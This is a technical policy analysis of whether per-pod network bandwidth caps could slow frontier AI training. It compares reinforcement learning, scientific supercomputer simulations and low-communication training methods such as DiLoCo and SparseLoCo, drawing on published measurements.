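Cursor tested part of this argument on a 30-billion-weight model. It gave three copies different amounts of additional pre-training on code, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards. This is weak evidence because it comes from three copies of one small model, but Cursor seems to have reached the same conclusion at a larger scale. It built Composer 2.5 on the same base as Composer 2, but it is training the next model, which is much larger, from scratch with ten times the total computing.

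Returns to reinforcement learning may also diminish quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that developers need about 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computing when it answers. Epoch AI, a research institute, replied that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast and that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning. If Ord is right, a developer who can't train new base models would soon find further rollouts too expensive.

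The evidence on the other side comes mainly from OpenAI's models. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and all of its gains over 18 months came from post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch also says that post-training is hard to scale up because it takes a lot of testing and good data.

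Composer 2 shows how far a company can get without pre-training its own base model. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had released publicly. On Cursor's own benchmark, the score rose from 36.0 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 percent for Composer 2, close to GPT-5.4's 63.9. The gains on public tests were smaller, from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and from 65.1 to 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Extra pre-training on code contributed to these gains, so they don't measure reinforcement learning alone.

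These arguments are compatible if a better base model raises the limit of what reinforcement learning can achieve and most developers are still below that limit. An agreement would then gain more from blocking pre-training the longer it lasted. In its first year or two, developers would keep improving existing base models, some of which are free to download. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pre-training, and that pre-training kept contributing to progress across the industry. Blocking it would remove a source of improvement even if reinforcement learning continued at full speed.

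A threshold that cleanly separated frontier training from legitimate computing would also have to slow reinforcement learning a hundredfold. None of the proposed caps does so when a developer starts from an existing base model. To detect this training, inspectors would have to check which weights a pod was running as well as how many bytes it received.

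## Scientific simulation on large supercomputers

Reinforcement learning can pass under a cap because its rollouts need so little bandwidth. Large scientific simulations, which the parties to an agreement would want to leave alone, have the opposite problem. Some of them send far more data between processors than AI training does, so a cap low enough to slow training would stop them first.

### Why simulations couple their processors

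A simulation of the weather, or of air flowing through a wind farm, divides space into cells. It calculates how the contents of each cell change over a short time step, then repeats this for thousands of steps. A large simulation doesn't fit in one processor's memory, so each processor takes a block of neighbouring cells. The processors have to exchange data in three main patterns.

Each cell's state depends on the cells next to it, and at the edge of a block some of those belong to another processor. Processors with adjoining blocks therefore swap copies of their outermost layers in a halo exchange. A cubic block with *n* cells along each side contains *n*³ cells and has about 6*n*² on its surface, so the data it sends per cell falls as 1/*n*, and processors with big blocks spend little time communicating. Halo exchanges happen at least once per time step, often many times, and mostly need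 bandwidth.

Other codes describe a flow as a sum of waves, which gives more accurate results from the same number of grid points. They convert between grid points and waves with the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which needs complete lines of points across the domain in all three directions. Any way of dividing the domain among processors splits some of those lines. The code therefore transforms the data along the directions it can, rearranges the array among the processors, and then transforms the rest. In this rearrangement, called a transpose, every processor sends a piece of its data to every other. Nearly the whole array moves, so transposes need a great deal of bandwidth.

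Many codes solve a huge set of equations at each time step, for example to find the pressure everywhere, by repeatedly improving a guess. In each iteration, the processors add up a few numbers across the whole machine to calculate the next correction. These global sums carry almost no data, but every processor waits for each result, so latency matters more than bandwidth. The solver in *Adaptive domain decomposition method for time-dependent problems with applications in fluid dynamics* (2026) performs two machine-wide exchanges per iteration, and a time step can take hundreds of iterations.

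*Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (Ibeid, Sakarda and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-byte message between random pairs of nodes took 3.1 microseconds on average on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. When other nodes deliberately flooded the network, global sums took 2.4 times as long. An uplink cap of 1 MB/s would let an 8-byte message through in less than 0.1 milliseconds, so it would slow global sums much less than it would slow halo exchanges or transposes.

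Programmers use the name all-reduce for both a global sum and the operation that averages gradients in training. A simulation may sum 8 bytes, while each Llama pod had to average about 812 GB.

### What the largest machines provide

Exascale computers can perform at least 10^18 operations per second on eight-byte (double-precision) numbers. Their injection bandwidth, the rate at which a node can send data into the network, is lower per chip than in AI clusters.

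A node can send 800 Gb/s on Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and 1.6 Tb/s on Aurora, according to *Towards exascale fully relativistic pseudopotential density functional theory calculations* (2026). *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026) puts the peak speed of a Frontier node at about 191 trillion double-precision operations per second. *Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025) gives a measured speed of 145 trillion per Aurora node. LLNL, the California laboratory that runs El Capitan, lists 100 GB/s (800 Gb/s) and a peak of 250.8 trillion per node.

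JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 5,900 nodes, each with four 200 Gb/s external links (*JUPITER CERN v02*). Inside a node, the links between each pair of GPUs run at 300 GB/s (RIKEN, *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar*, 2025), twelve times the speed of one external link. JUPITER has reached 10^18 operations per second in the test that ranks the world's supercomputers (heise online, *Forschungszentrum Jülich celebrates Europe's first Exaflops Supercomputer*), or about 170 trillion per node.

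| Machine | Accelerators per node | Bandwidth per node, each direction | Bandwidth per accelerator | Bytes per 1,000 double-precision operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 4 | 100 GB/s | 25 GB/s | 0.5 |
| Aurora | 6 | 200 GB/s | 33 GB/s | 1.4 |
| El Capitan | 4 | 100 GB/s | 25 GB/s | 0.4 |
| JUPITER | 4 | 100 GB/s | 25 GB/s | 0.6 |
| Typical H100 training cluster | 8 | 400 GB/s | 50 GB/s | — |

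The last column uses peak speeds for Frontier and El Capitan and measured speeds for the other two, which makes Aurora and JUPITER look somewhat better. It has no figure for the training cluster because AI developers work in lower precision. In half precision (two-byte numbers), the two kinds of machine can send almost the same amount of data per operation. El Capitan can send about 0.06 bytes for every 1,000 operations, and an H100 with a 400 Gb/s link can send 0.05.

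Programs rarely get the full rated bandwidth. When Ibeid and colleagues had 9,658 Aurora nodes all send data to one another, as in a transpose, the network carried 229 TB/s. That is about 24 GB/s per node, or 12 percent of the rated injection bandwidth.

### An older control on the same quantity

Governments limited exports of fast links between computers long before they restricted AI chips. The US Commerce Control List sets out goods that may need an export licence. Its entry 4A003.g covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers through external links faster than 2 GB/s in one direction. Each network link on Frontier or El Capitan runs at 25 GB/s, more than twelve times that limit.

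Paragraph g has some of the same weaknesses as the 600 GB/s limit on chips. It limits the speed of each link but not how many links a buyer installs, and it exempts passive cables and ordinary network cards, which today carry most of the traffic in a cluster. A neighbouring paragraph covers assemblies designed to join processors into a computer above the entry's speed limit.

Officials have had to keep revising the entry, 4A003. One amendment raised its limit on computing speed almost sevenfold, from 28 billion to 190 billion theoretical operations per second. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issues the chip rules, revised the entry again in 2023 to match decisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. Such a rule can keep specialized equipment from foreign buyers, but it doesn't slow existing machines.

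### How much of the time goes on communication

*GPU-enabled extreme-scale turbulence simulations* (Yeung, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a code that simulates turbulent flow with fast Fourier transforms. Its largest grid has 32,768 points along each side, 35 trillion in all, and fills the memory of 4,096 Frontier nodes. A time step took 12.07 seconds, and the nodes spent 8.48 of them, or 70 percent, exchanging data.

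Each step requires 14 transposes, and each node handles about 34 GB per transpose, so a node sends roughly 480 GB per step. Yeung and colleagues also ran a grid small enough for a single node, where the exchanges took only 45 percent of the time because the links between chips in a node are faster than the links between nodes. With eight nodes, the share rose to 77 percent.

Ibeid and colleagues tested codes that do more calculation between exchanges. Nekbone, a test program that mimics a fluid-flow code, performs halo exchanges and global sums in every solver iteration. It kept over 95 percent of its efficiency on up to 4,096 Aurora nodes. LAMMPS, which simulates molecules, kept over 85 percent on 9,216 nodes with 254 billion atoms. HACC, a cosmology code, uses FFTs to calculate long-range gravity, but it kept 97 percent on 8,192 nodes because it also does a lot of computing on short-range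 forces.

Those percentages measure weak scaling, where the problem grows with the machine. A high percentage means only that communication doesn't take a growing share of the time as the machine grows. Yeung and colleagues' code spends most of its time communicating, yet its weak scaling is 98.9 percent when the grid and the machine both grow eightfold to the largest size. So good weak scaling isn't evidence that a code could run under a cap.

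Spreading a fixed problem over more nodes, called strong scaling, is harder because each block shrinks and its surface grows relative to its volume. For STREAmS-2, a code for high-speed flows that needs neighbouring values to calculate derivatives, *High-speed turbulent flows towards the exascale* (2023) reports weak scaling efficiency above 97 percent. On 32 nodes, its strong scaling efficiency was above 80 percent on a machine with a Slingshot network, the type that Frontier uses, but only 55 to 65 percent on a machine with InfiniBand. Weather forecasters depend on strong scaling because they have to finish each forecast before the weather arrives.

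### Two simulations under a cap

If regulators divided Frontier into 32-node pods, each with 128 accelerators like the pods in Scher and Thiergart's proposal, the turbulence run would occupy 128 pods. A transpose sends data evenly to all the nodes, so more than 99 percent of the traffic would cross a pod boundary, and each pod would have to send about 15.3 TB per step. Without communication, a step takes about 3.6 seconds, so each pod's natural rate is about 4.2 TB/s, 32 times the 131 GB/s that a Llama pod needed for conventional training.

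A halo exchange needs much less bandwidth. Ibeid and colleagues ran the wind-farm code AMR-Wind with 1,024 × 768 × 256 cells on each Aurora node. Its domain grows only sideways as they add nodes, so a rectangular pod of 20 nodes (120 accelerators) would hold about 4 billion cells, with only 4 million on its boundary. One boundary layer of one eight-byte quantity is 32.5 MB. Assuming that a time step takes one second and the code sends 100 such layers per step, the pod would need about 3.3 GB/s.

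The slowdown formula compares a capped run with one on an infinitely fast network. Communication over Frontier's real network already takes up most of the turbulence code's step time, so for that code the table compares the capped time with the actual 12.07 seconds instead. The last column uses the unmodified formula, in which computing and sending happen one after the other.

| Uplink cap per pod | Time for one turbulence step | Turbulence slowdown | Halo-exchange slowdown |
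|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 GB/s (25 Gb/s) | 81 minutes | about 400 | about 2 |
| 125 MB/s | 34 hours | about 10,000 | about 27 |
| 1 MB/s | 6 months | about 1.3 million | about 3,250 |

All three caps would therefore slow both codes by more than a few percent. Keeping the turbulence code within 5 percent of its normal speed would require a cap of about 1.7 TB/s, thirteen times what conventional Llama training needs. For the halo-exchange code, the cap would have to be about 65 GB/s. Under that cap, a conventional Llama run would take at most about three times as long, and low-communication training would hardly slow.

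A cap also limits simulations more severely than it limits training. A developer who can't link pods can still train the model on one pod, but the turbulence simulation can't run on one because its 35 trillion points don't fit in a pod's memory. The largest grid that fits has 6,144 points per side, which is about 150 times fewer points in total.

Simulations that fit inside one pod would run at full speed, and much everyday scientific computing is of that size, but researchers would still have to move the results out. Yeung and colleagues' code saves about 8 bytes per grid point each time it records the state of the flow, so one snapshot of a grid with 6,144 points per side takes up 1.9 TB. Moving that out of the pod would take about four hours at 125 MB/s and three weeks at 1 MB/s. The nodes can calculate statistics during the run instead, as Yeung and colleagues do, but researchers often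 want the full data so that others can analyse it later.

Programmers could redesign some codes to communicate less, much as DeepSeek redesigned its training. *A pencil-distributed finite-difference solver for extreme-scale calculations of turbulent wall flows* (2025) compares two methods of solving the same equations on 1,024 GPUs. The first transposes the whole array, and the data exchange this requires was its main bottleneck. The second solves most of each problem locally and sends only boundary values, which cut the solver's all-to-all exchange to 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the running time. *Towards exascale fully relativistic pseudopotential density functional theory calculations* describes a quantum-mechanical code that compresses its messages and uses lower precision where it can.

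Such savings help, but they depend on the equations. Model training can use late or approximate gradients as long as the model still learns, but a flow simulation usually needs correct values from the neighbouring block before the next step can start.

### The Ultra Ethernet profiles

Network engineers have had to decide how far the needs of AI and scientific computing differ, because they want to sell the same equipment for both. Ultra Ethernet is an open standard for fast networks, published in 2025 by a consortium that includes AMD, Broadcom, HPE, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*, who wrote the specification, explain that it has three profiles, or sets of features that a device can support:

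- **AI Base** is the simplest. It leaves most of the work of sorting messages to software.
- **AI Full** adds exact tag matching, which lets the network hardware put each message in the right place by its label.
- **HPC**, for high-performance computing, also allows wildcards, so that a program can accept a message without specifying its label in advance. Many simulations rely on MPI, a standard way of passing messages that needs this feature.

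The profiles differ in how a device handles arriving messages, while the cables, switches and link speeds can be the same. The HPC profile includes everything in AI Base. An HPC device that also supports deferrable sends, a feature for the group exchanges common in AI, can offer AI Full as well. Two devices that support several profiles use the best one they share.

This is fairly strong evidence that the two needs coincide, since it comes from engineers who had good reasons to notice a difference. It also means the profile would be a poor label for inspectors. Software can average gradients over an HPC connection, so a developer could declare a simulation and then use the network to train a model.

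### Could another property separate them?

**Latency** would make a poor cap because added delay hurts tightly coupled simulations far more than training, but an inspector might still use it as a test. Adding a millisecond to each exchange should noticeably slow a program that performs hundreds of sums per second, while a disguised training run would barely slow down. The test would fail for FFT codes. The turbulence code transposes its data only 14 times in a 12-second step, so an extra millisecond would hardly affect it, and it uses more bandwidth than training does. A cheater could also pass the test by adding useless small exchanges.

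**Message size** has similar limits. An 8-byte sum is easy to tell from a gradient exchange, but a transpose can resemble one. When Yeung and colleagues ran their code on eight nodes, each process sent pieces of 64 MiB. On 4,096 nodes the pieces were only 0.125 MiB, and the bandwidth per process fell from 8.7 to 5.6 GB/s, partly because the network handles small messages less efficiently. If that is typical, a developer who cut gradients into small pieces to imitate a simulation would lose only about a third of the bandwidth.

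Arithmetic precision looks like a more promising way to separate simulation from AI training. Traditional simulations use double-precision (eight-byte) numbers because small rounding errors can build up over thousands of steps, while AI developers train in two-byte or even one-byte numbers. Manufacturers can also set the speed of each precision separately, as Nvidia did when it slowed double-precision arithmetic on the H800. A regulator could ask for chips with fast double-precision arithmetic and no fast low-precision units, and exempt them from the cap.

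Existing supercomputers support both double-precision arithmetic and the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Each GPU in Aurora has units for double precision and separate matrix units for low precision. On Aurora, Ibeid and colleagues measured 1.01 × 10^18 operations per second on the standard double-precision test, and 11.64 × 10^18 on a version that does most of the work in lower precision. El Capitan's peak speed is 6.3 times as high in half precision as in double. According to the Jülich slides, JUPITER can perform more than 10^18 operations per second in double precision and more than 70 × 10^18 in 8-bit AI arithmetic.

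Switching off the low-precision units would therefore slow training on El Capitan or Aurora by roughly 6 to 12 times, far less than a hundredfold. Based on peak speed alone, El Capitan restricted to double precision could repeat the 54-day stretch of Llama's training in about ten months. In practice it would take longer, because eight-byte numbers need four times as much memory as two-byte ones and take longer to move.

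A double-precision rule would also exclude a lot of science. The turbulence code stores its data in single precision (four bytes), and using double precision on the same grid would double both the memory needed and the data sent. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025) reports the peak speed of its simulations on 9,000 Frontier nodes in single precision. More programmers now mix precisions to save time, so a rule based on precision would probably become less accurate.

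### AI models that do science

Some researchers now train neural networks to imitate simulations, because a trained network can predict a result much faster than the original code can calculate it. Some neural operators, one type of these networks, contain Fourier transforms, so training them is AI training in which processors exchange data as they do in a simulation.

The standard way to spread a Fourier transform over many GPUs is to transpose the data, as in a turbulence code. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a method that needs less communication. Each GPU calculates its contribution to the strengths of a few important waves, and the GPUs then add up only those contributions. In one test, communication took less than 20 milliseconds, compared with 891 for an earlier design. On a 128-point cubic grid over four GPUs in one node, communication took 3.4 percent of the time. On a 64-point grid over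 eight GPUs in two nodes, it took 11 of 26 milliseconds, because each GPU had less computing to do between exchanges.

Low-precision arithmetic, all-reduce operations and heavy traffic between pods would give an inspector good reason to suspect forbidden training, but training a neural operator could produce all three. Supercomputer centres also plan for this kind of work. Allen and colleagues say that Argonne designed Aurora for simulation, data science and machine learning, so even a machine reserved for science would train AI models.

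An agreement could leave the few exascale machines uncapped and inspect the programs they run. El Capitan's half-precision peak equals that of about 18,000 H100s, less than a tenth of the peak of the Meta cluster of 83,000 GB200s, so exempting it would leave only a small amount of AI computing open to misuse. But researchers also run simulations on many smaller university and company clusters, and inspectors would find it much harder to check the programs on all of them.

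## Training methods that communicate less

Model training tolerates late or approximate gradients, so replicas don't have to synchronize fully at every step. When Scher and Thiergart chose their example cap, they guessed that developers could use this to cut communication by a factor of 10,000. Several groups have since trained models with far less communication than usual, so there is now some evidence to check that guess against.

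### How DiLoCo works

Most of the newer methods build on Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues described in *DiLoCo* (2023). They worked at Google DeepMind and adapted a technique for training on data scattered over many separate devices. One round goes like this:

1. All *M* replicas start from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each replica trains alone for *H* steps on its own text, using an ordinary optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes).
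3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the shared ones. The difference shows how far it has moved.
4. The replicas average these differences. Call the average Δ.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and applies it to the shared weights. Every replica then copies the result and starts the next round.

The outer optimizer has a memory, *v*, of the earlier averages:

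new *v* = μ × *v* + Δ

new θ = θ − η × (Δ + μ × new *v*)

Here μ sets how much of the memory carries over, typically 0.9, and η is the size of the outer step. Suppose a shared weight is 0.500 and two replicas move it to 0.480 and 0.490. Δ is then 0.015. If *v* was zero and η is 0.7, the new shared weight is 0.480, which is further from 0.500 than the simple average of 0.485. Douillard and colleagues found that simple averaging, without the memory, performed poorly.

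Each exchange still moves a number for every weight, as gradient synchronization does, but it happens once every *H* steps.

The first tests used a small model, with 150 million weights. Douillard and colleagues trained it in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight replicas then continued for 64,000 steps, exchanging updates every 500 steps, so they communicated only 128 times. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, and a data-parallel run with the same amount of text and computing reached 15.30. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. The comparison slightly favors DiLoCo, because the data-parallel run used a batch eight times the usual size, and the extra text in a large batch often adds little. Running eight times as many steps with the usual batch size gave 14.72, but would have taken eight times as long.

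Perplexity was 2.9 percent worse with 1,000 steps between exchanges than with 50. Going from 8 replicas to 64 used eight times as much computing but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The small gain from adding replicas is the more important weakness for a cap on pods, because a frontier developer would have to link hundreds of pods.

### Spreading out the traffic and ending the lock-step

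DiLoCo cuts total traffic but not peak traffic, because every replica sends all its changes at once. The replicas then wait for the average before they continue training. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the weights into fragments and synchronizes each one at a different step, which replaces the burst with a steady flow. The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit, so a developer under a cap doesn't have to stop computing to send data. They take in the average a few steps later, which does little harm if the delay is short.

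The replicas still have to keep pace with one another, so one slow or broken machine can hold up all of them. In April 2026 a Google group removed this constraint in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), which divides a cluster into "learners" that never wait for each other. A central program called the syncer runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared weights. When a fragment of the weights is due for an update, the syncer collects it from whichever learners are ready, waits briefly for the rest, and gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. It then sends the updated fragment back to all the learners.

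The main motive was reliability. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In the team's simulation of such a cluster, ordinary training did useful work only 58 percent of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips. Training with eight learners was productive 88 percent of the time. Large laboratories therefore have a reason to improve these methods even if nobody caps their networks.

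The team used 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps, so a learner sends a twenty-fourth of the model at each step. In one of its simulations, keeping the chips busy 90 percent of the time required 104 Gb/s with ordinary training and 1.7 Gb/s with Decoupled DiLoCo. Rounding the changes to four bits per weight lowered the Decoupled DiLoCo figure to 0.43 Gb/s, or about 54 MB/s, and raised the prediction error on unseen text by only 0.09 percent. Rounding to two bits raised the error by 32 percent, so this kind of compression has a fairly sharp limit.

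Model quality held up well with eight learners. The team compared ordinary training with its own method on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, and on two mixture-of-experts models that use 2.8 and 3.8 billion weights per token. After a trillion tokens of training, the 5-billion-weight model trained with the team's method averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. These differences are small enough to be noise.

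### Training across several sites

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team also trained a model with 12 billion weights using eight learners spread across the Midwest, South, West and Great Plains of the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight learners in one data centre, because each exchange finished while the learners were computing. Ordinary data-parallel training over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since a large project would reserve fast connections between its sites in advance.

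Another experiment added spare chips at distant sites for part of a run. When four times the usual number of learners were available for half of the computing, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62 percent of the normal time, compared with 80 percent for ordinary training. The faster training would be useful to companies with spare chips in many places.

These experiments used on the order of a thousand physical chips and trained models far below frontier size. They are good evidence that a developer can link a few large sites over ordinary long-distance connections. An agreement that applied only to the links between data centres would therefore do little to stop training.

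They are much weaker evidence about a cap on pods, because a learner can span many pods. The team describes each learner as a scaled-down version of an ordinary training job, which can contain many replicas that synchronize their gradients at every step. If eight learners shared 100,000 chips, each would have 12,500, or almost a hundred pods of 128. A cap on every pod would break up these learners. The developer would then need roughly one learner per pod, or about 650 in Meta's cluster of 83,000 GPUs.

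### Compressing the updates

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* what seems to be the largest training run so far with low-communication replicas no bigger than a pod. They trained a 72-billion-weight model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using computers that volunteers connected over the internet. Anyone could join, and a validator program scored each contribution and rewarded useful ones through a blockchain. Up to 20 replicas took part at a time, 16.9 on average, and each ran on at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

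SparseLoCo keeps DiLoCo's rounds but has each replica send only a small part of its changes. After 30 steps, a replica divides its changes into blocks of 4,096 and picks the 64 largest in each block. It rounds each of these to 2 bits and adds a 12-bit label for its position. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits in the usual four-byte format to 896, a factor of 146.

Throwing away 63 out of every 64 changes would ruin the training if they were gone for good. The replica therefore stores what it didn't send and adds it to the next round's changes:

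new leftover = 0.95 × old leftover + changes − what was sent

If a weight moves slightly in the same direction every round, those small changes add up in the leftover until they are large enough to send. This may be why two bits were enough here, when the same rounding without a leftover did so much damage in Google's test.

By this arithmetic, an update for 72 billion weights is about 2 GB instead of 288 GB. Each round had 20 minutes of computing followed by an average of 70 seconds of communication and related work, so the GPUs computed for 94.5 percent of the time. At that pace the run would have needed about 5,500 rounds and lasted around 80 days.

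The reported link speeds don't quite fit. Lidin and colleagues assume that no replica received more than 500 Mb/s or sent more than 110 Mb/s. At those speeds, sending 2 GB takes over two minutes, and receiving the updates of 19 other replicas takes about ten. Both would fit roughly into 70 seconds if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make the links eight times as fast. The run may therefore be weaker evidence about home-grade connections than the text suggests, although this wouldn't change the size of the updates.

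The finished model did about as well as two older models of similar size trained in ordinary clusters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5 for LLM360's K2. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6, against 84.3 for Llama 2 and 82.9 for K2. Lidin and colleagues say the comparison isn't fully controlled. The models learned from different data, and Llama 2 had almost twice as much. The team did not train the same 72-billion-weight model in the ordinary way, so nobody knows how much the compression reduced quality at that size.

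The run was also small by current standards. Assuming about six operations per weight per token, it took roughly 5 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of the 10^26 threshold in the revoked executive order.

### What happens as replicas multiply

To defeat a pod cap, DiLoCo has to work with hundreds of replicas. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) has the best measurements of how much extra replicas degrade training. It covers models with 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, trained with 1, 2, 4 or 8 replicas and 30 steps between exchanges. Models of the same size were trained on the same amount of text regardless of the number of replicas, so the comparison with ordinary training is fair.

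With eight replicas, the prediction error was 3.9 percent higher than with ordinary training for the smallest model and 1.1 percent higher for the largest, so the gap shrinks as models grow. The gap widens as replicas are added. At 2.4 billion weights, two replicas did slightly better than ordinary training, four did 0.3 percent worse and eight did 1.1 percent worse. Charles and colleagues used these patterns to predict results for models of 4 and 10 billion weights, and the predictions held.

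The 1.1 percent gap means that a developer would waste about a fifth of the computing by splitting the run among eight replicas. Interpolating between the ordinary models suggests that one with about 2.1 billion weights would have reached the same error as the 2.4-billion-weight model that eight replicas trained. Since the amount of text also grew with the size of the model, the smaller model would have needed about a fifth less computing. That waste is expensive for a company but trivial compared with the hundredfold slowdown that a cap is supposed to cause.

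It is much harder to say whether the waste stays tolerable with 650 replicas. One reason for the waste is that the replicas' changes point in nearly unrelated directions. If *M* changes of equal length are at right angles to one another, their average is 1/√*M* as long as each. The average is 35 percent as long with eight replicas and 4 percent with 650. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that its learners' changes were almost exactly at right angles. Averaging their lengths and directions separately raised the average image score of a small model with 16 learners from 28.2 to 33.6, still below the 37.6 reached with eight learners. The team expects larger models and more text to reduce the gap, which fits what Charles and colleagues found.

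Replicas also drift apart between exchanges, since each follows its own text. Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, derive a limit on the drift for a simplified case in which both optimizers are plain gradient descent. The average squared distance between two replicas is at most

2 × η² × σ² × *H* × *F*

where η is now the step size of the replicas' own optimizer, σ² measures the noise in their gradients and *F* depends on how thoroughly they average. Ordinary DiLoCo has an *F* of 1. If the averaging overlaps the next round of computing completely, *F* is 2, however many replicas there are. The limit grows in proportion to *H*, which helps to explain why very long gaps between exchanges do harm.

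Two other groups tackled these losses in 2026:

- Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, tested up to 128 replicas. They confirm that DiLoCo gets worse than ordinary training, for the same computing, as replicas or steps between exchanges increase. Their alternative, IsoLoCo, borrows a technique for merging separately trained models. It breaks the combined changes into independent directions and gives them all equal strength, so that a few dominant directions don't drown out the rest. IsoLoCo's lead over DiLoCo grew with the number of replicas, and it closed much of the gap to ordinary training.
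- He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLoCo*, let the gap between exchanges vary during the run. Later in training the steps are smaller, so replicas can go longer without exchanging anything. This saved 27 percent of the exchanges compared with DiLoCo at similar quality, a useful amount for an engineer but a small one next to the thousandfold differences that matter for a cap.

The table shows how much ground the tests cover.

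| Work | Most replicas tested | Weights in that model | Weights in the largest model | Steps between exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues | 64 | 150 million | 400 million | 500 |
| Charles and colleagues | 8 | 2.4 billion | 10 billion | 30 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo Team | 16 | 2 billion | 12 billion | 24 |
| Horoi and colleagues | 128 | 178 million | 1 billion | 30 |
| Lidin and colleagues | 20 | 72 billion | 72 billion | 30 |

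Researchers have tried many replicas with tiny models, and 20 replicas with a fairly large one. A frontier run under a pod cap would need hundreds of replicas and a model with a trillion weights or more. DiLoCo works better with larger models but worse with more replicas.

### The slowdown, recomputed

The table estimates what a cap would do if Covenant's settings worked at frontier scale. An update for a trillion weights would be about 27 GB. If a step takes 10 seconds, as in the earlier example of conventional training, a pod computes for five minutes between exchanges. The table also assumes 20 replicas and that computing and communication alternate, as they did in Covenant's run.

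| Cap per pod, each direction | Time to send one update | Slowdown from sending alone | Time to receive the other 19 updates | Slowdown including downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 KB/s | 2.5 days | 730 | 48 days | 13,900 |
| 1 MB/s | 7.6 hours | 92 | 6 days | 1,730 |
| 10 MB/s | 46 minutes | 10 | 14 hours | 174 |
| 125 MB/s | 3.6 minutes | 1.7 | 69 minutes | 15 |

If we count only the time spent sending updates, Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s would hardly matter, because a pod could send each update during the next five minutes of computing without losing any time. A cap of 10 MB/s, which leaves a modern rack some bandwidth to serve text, would slow training by a factor of about ten, far less than a hundred.

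In Covenant's run, however, each replica downloaded every other replica's update from shared storage and did the averaging itself. Each one therefore received 19 times as much as it sent, and the amount grows with every replica that joins. For the trillion-weight model, each replica would download about 520 GB per round. Under a cap of 125 MB/s, 20 pods would train only 1.35 times as fast as one pod, and no number of pods would reach 1.4 times. Under 10 MB/s, linked pods would be slower than a single pod. The slowdowns above 20 in the last column would therefore not occur in a run of 20 pods, because the developer would use one pod instead. They would matter in larger runs, where the downloads would also be larger.

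A developer could avoid this by having a central server do the averaging, as Scher and Thiergart assumed. But the average would be much less sparse than the updates that go into it, because each replica sends changes for one weight in 64, and hundreds of replicas would together change nearly every weight. If the server returned the full average at four bits per weight, the precision that worked in Google's tests, each pod would receive 500 GB per round, about as much as in the 20-replica case, however many replicas there were.

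The server could instead compress the average a second time, to 27 GB, and save what that compression drops for later rounds. Lidin and colleagues didn't do this, so its effect on quality is unknown. In a method from Koneputugodage and colleagues, each replica averages with one randomly chosen partner at a time. One exchange roughly halves the squared disagreement among the replicas, and the traffic per replica stays the same however many there are. In their tests on models of up to about a billion weights, the variants trained about as well as DiLoCo. But they sent the changes uncompressed, and compression might not work well with such approximate averaging.

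How low a cap would have to be depends on how tightly developers can compress the average they send back to the pods. If they have to send the full average at four bits, training on Covenant's settings has a natural rate of about 1.7 GB/s per pod, and a cap of 17 MB/s would slow it a hundredfold. A rack of current GPUs needs only 1.4 to 5.4 MB/s to serve text, which is well below that cap. If developers learn to compress the average as tightly as the updates, the natural rate drops to 91 MB/s. The same slowdown would then require a cap of 0.9 MB/s, which is too low for serving text.

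Scher and Thiergart's guess holds up fairly well against these numbers. Covenant's replicas sent about 2,200 times less data than they would have by sending two-byte gradients at every step, so the assumed 10,000-fold saving still favoured the developer by a factor of more than four. The saving was only a little over a hundredfold when downloads are included.

### Why the extrapolation is uncertain

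The slowdown from a bandwidth cap depends heavily on the length of a step. Covenant's steps took 40 seconds rather than ten, so a cap of 10 MB/s would slow the sending side by a factor of only 3.3. But hundreds of pods can't all take long steps without processing an enormous batch. If 650 pods of H100s each computed for ten seconds on a dense trillion-weight model, they would together process around 55 million tokens per step, more than three times Llama's batch. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training, though they tested this on much smaller models. If the batch had to be smaller, the steps would be shorter and the traffic higher.

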